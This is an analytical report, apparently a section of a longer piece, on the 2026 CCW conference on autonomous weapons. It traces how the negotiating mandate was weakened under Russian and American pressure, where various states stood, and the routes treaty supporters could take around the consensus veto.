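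The conference lost time on its first day, when Russia blocked the agenda. Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026) describes a dispute over observers' rights. Russia had raised a similar issue in August, when it accepted the expert group's rules of procedure only on the understanding that non-governmental organisations would not accuse states of anything. According to 日本時事新聞, which read the adopted final document, the conference never adopted its agenda or rules of procedure. Such delays mostly hurt the governments that want a result, because a government content with existing law loses nothing if the week ends without one.

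*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold 2026) traces the wording of the mandate through the last two days. Magnus Løvold writes for Lex International, which favours a treaty, so his judgements are not neutral, but his account of the successive drafts is unusually detailed.

| When | What the expert group would do | What had changed |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 | – |
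| Thursday evening | "Negotiate" or "consider and formulate" either a protocol or one or more "instruments" | Every key term was now in dispute |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mainly to specify and codify existing law | New rules only "where appropriate" |
| Friday night | Negotiate an instrument with binding and non-binding parts | The word "protocol" went, after a brief "presumption" in its favour |
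| About 2:00 on Saturday | Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument that includes prohibitions and restrictions | No promise that any of it would be binding |
| By 3:30 | Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument | "Negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions" went |

Supporters of a treaty made most of these concessions to win over Russia and the United States. The Russian head of delegation reportedly said that he had no instructions from Moscow to agree to any negotiations. Whether or not this was true, it gave him a strong bargaining position, because other delegates could not persuade him to agree if he had no authority to do so.

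Russia and the United States may have behaved differently. Diplomats told the Guardian that Russia was filibustering while American delegates sought a statement everyone could accept, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), a summary of the newspaper's report. Løvold puts more of the blame on both governments.

Under the final document, the expert group will meet for ten days a year, starting on 1 March 2027, and report to the parties in 2028. Its report is to recommend what legal form the instrument should take, including whether it should be a binding protocol. The group has to agree on that recommendation by consensus, and the parties then have to agree on what to do with it. A government that opposes a protocol will therefore have at least two more chances to block one.

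The parties had already used the word "elaborate" in 2021, when they asked the group to "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures", according to the United Nations (2022). In 2023 they asked for "a set of elements of an instrument", a phrase that the United Nations (2025) repeats in a later report, and in 2026 they asked for the instrument itself. This is progress over five years, but the slow pace suits the governments that least want an instrument. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" but conceded that the glass might be half empty, ABC News reported.

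Reluctant governments did not get everything they wanted. The United States had asked for a five-year mandate and got two years. It got the ten meeting days a year it wanted, but not a decision that the instrument would be voluntary. Russia had said in September that the CCW was the best forum for the subject and that discussing it elsewhere would be counterproductive. Ending the conference without a mandate would have encouraged treaty supporters to take the subject elsewhere, so Russia also had a reason to accept something. This gave treaty supporters enough leverage to obtain a deadline, but not to keep the word "negotiate".

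### The supporters of a narrow ban in November

Governments that had once proposed narrow bans took different sides at the conference. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, China expressed support for a new protocol or at least willingness to accept one. This fits its 2022 proposal for a legally binding instrument, but China had abstained in the General Assembly a few weeks before the conference, and in September it had asked only for a mandate that everyone could accept.

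Reports about France and Germany conflict. Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), another summary of Guardian reporting, says both belonged to a coalition of 50 states that asked for a strict negotiating mandate on 22 October. A month later, the Guardian listed them among governments that resisted a new law and preferred a non-binding agreement. They may have wanted formal negotiations while leaving open whether the result would be binding, as in their joint paper of 2022. But that would be hard to reconcile with the October proposal, which called for a draft protocol. In September, France had said that the mandate could be for negotiations, but that it would work towards whatever could win consensus.

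Norway, which co-sponsored the same 2022 paper, said in September that negotiators should aim for a binding instrument, perhaps combined with voluntary guidelines. Japan, South Korea and the United Kingdom, which were among the governments behind the American-led articles, reportedly preferred a non-binding text in November.

In November, states seem to have disagreed more about the treaty's legal force than about the level of human control. China would ban very few weapons and Austria many, yet both were apparently prepared to discuss a protocol. The United States has proposed prohibitions that in some cases go further than China's, but it did not want them in a treaty. If the level of control had been the main obstacle, governments that favour narrow bans would probably have sided with each other, and they did not. On the last night, delegates also fought mostly over words about the form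 of the result, such as "negotiate", "protocol" and "binding".

This does not mean states have settled how much control they want. The September report contained no ban on weapons outside human control or on weapons that target people, so delegates had little reason to argue about either ban in November. Russia's objection to the phrase "prohibitions and restrictions" was partly about content, and the rest of that argument will probably return when the expert group starts drafting.

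### Routes around the veto

Article 8 of the CCW offers a partial way around the veto, because it lets a majority of the parties force a conference on a new protocol. A majority is now 65 states, and 70 have already said they are ready to negotiate. Panama suggested exploring this option in September, and a working paper by Belgium, France, Germany and Singapore had listed it. But Article 8 also requires such a conference to adopt protocols "in the same manner as this Convention", and states adopted the convention by consensus in 1980. Opponents could not prevent the conference from meeting, but they could argue that it needed their agreement to adopt a protocol.

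States could also turn to the General Assembly, where no country has a veto and states outside the CCW can take part. Egypt, which has signed the convention but not ratified it, would have as much say there as any other state. On the last day in November, its delegation shouted at the conference chair over the exclusion of non-member countries, according to Bot Mutiny's summary. The Assembly held consultations on autonomous weapons in New York in May 2025. China and the United States spoke, as did countries that want a treaty, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Statements to the 2025 Informal Consultations on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025).

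The Arms Trade Treaty is a useful precedent. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked it at a UN conference that made decisions by consensus. A few days later, its supporters took the same text to the General Assembly, which adopted it by 154 votes to three. Russia has never joined and the United States has not ratified it, but China, which abstained in the vote, joined in 2020.

The third option is a separate treaty, negotiated by the governments that want one. After talks in the CCW failed to produce a ban on anti-personnel mines in 1996, Canada invited willing states to write their own, and they signed it in December 1997. After a CCW review conference refused to negotiate on cluster munitions in 2006, Norway did the same. Talks began in February 2007 and produced a treaty in May 2008. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch was presumably thinking of a timetable like this when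 she told the Guardian that states can negotiate a treaty in 15 months.

The cluster munitions treaty also affected negotiations in the CCW. In 2011 the United States, Russia, China and others supported a weaker protocol that would have allowed some cluster munitions. About 50 states objected because they already had a stronger treaty and feared that the new text would make those weapons seem acceptable again. The protocol failed. In the invented example, these states are like the government that would accept a 9 and blocks a draft rated 2 because it finally has a better alternative. Even a credible threat to leave could therefore help supporters of a wide ban resist pressure to accept a weaker text in the talks that begin in March 2027.

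The main objection to leaving the CCW is that the most important countries would not follow. The United States, Russia, China and India have joined neither the mine treaty nor the cluster munitions treaty. Russia and Ukraine have used cluster munitions in their war, and the United States supplied them to Ukraine from 2023. Singapore told the preparatory meeting in September that a binding instrument would hardly be effective if the states most capable of developing and using autonomous weapons did not join. South Africa wanted a negotiating mandate but warned against moving the subject out of the CCW, and India opposed creating a parallel set of rules.

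A treaty without the military powers would still bind the countries that joined, including any that might otherwise buy such weapons, and could discourage companies and banks in those countries from producing or financing them. It could also make joint operations awkward for non-members whose allies had joined. How much it would limit drones is uncertain, because software is easier to copy and hide than a cluster-bomb factory.

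A wide ban could be worth having without Russia and the United States, because dozens of other governments might otherwise buy sentry guns or drones that hunt people. A narrow ban would change very little for those governments, since few of them would ever build a weapon that nobody controls. Its main attraction is that the military powers might sign it, so it makes sense mostly in a forum where they are present. In November, two of those powers would not agree to negotiate even a narrow ban.
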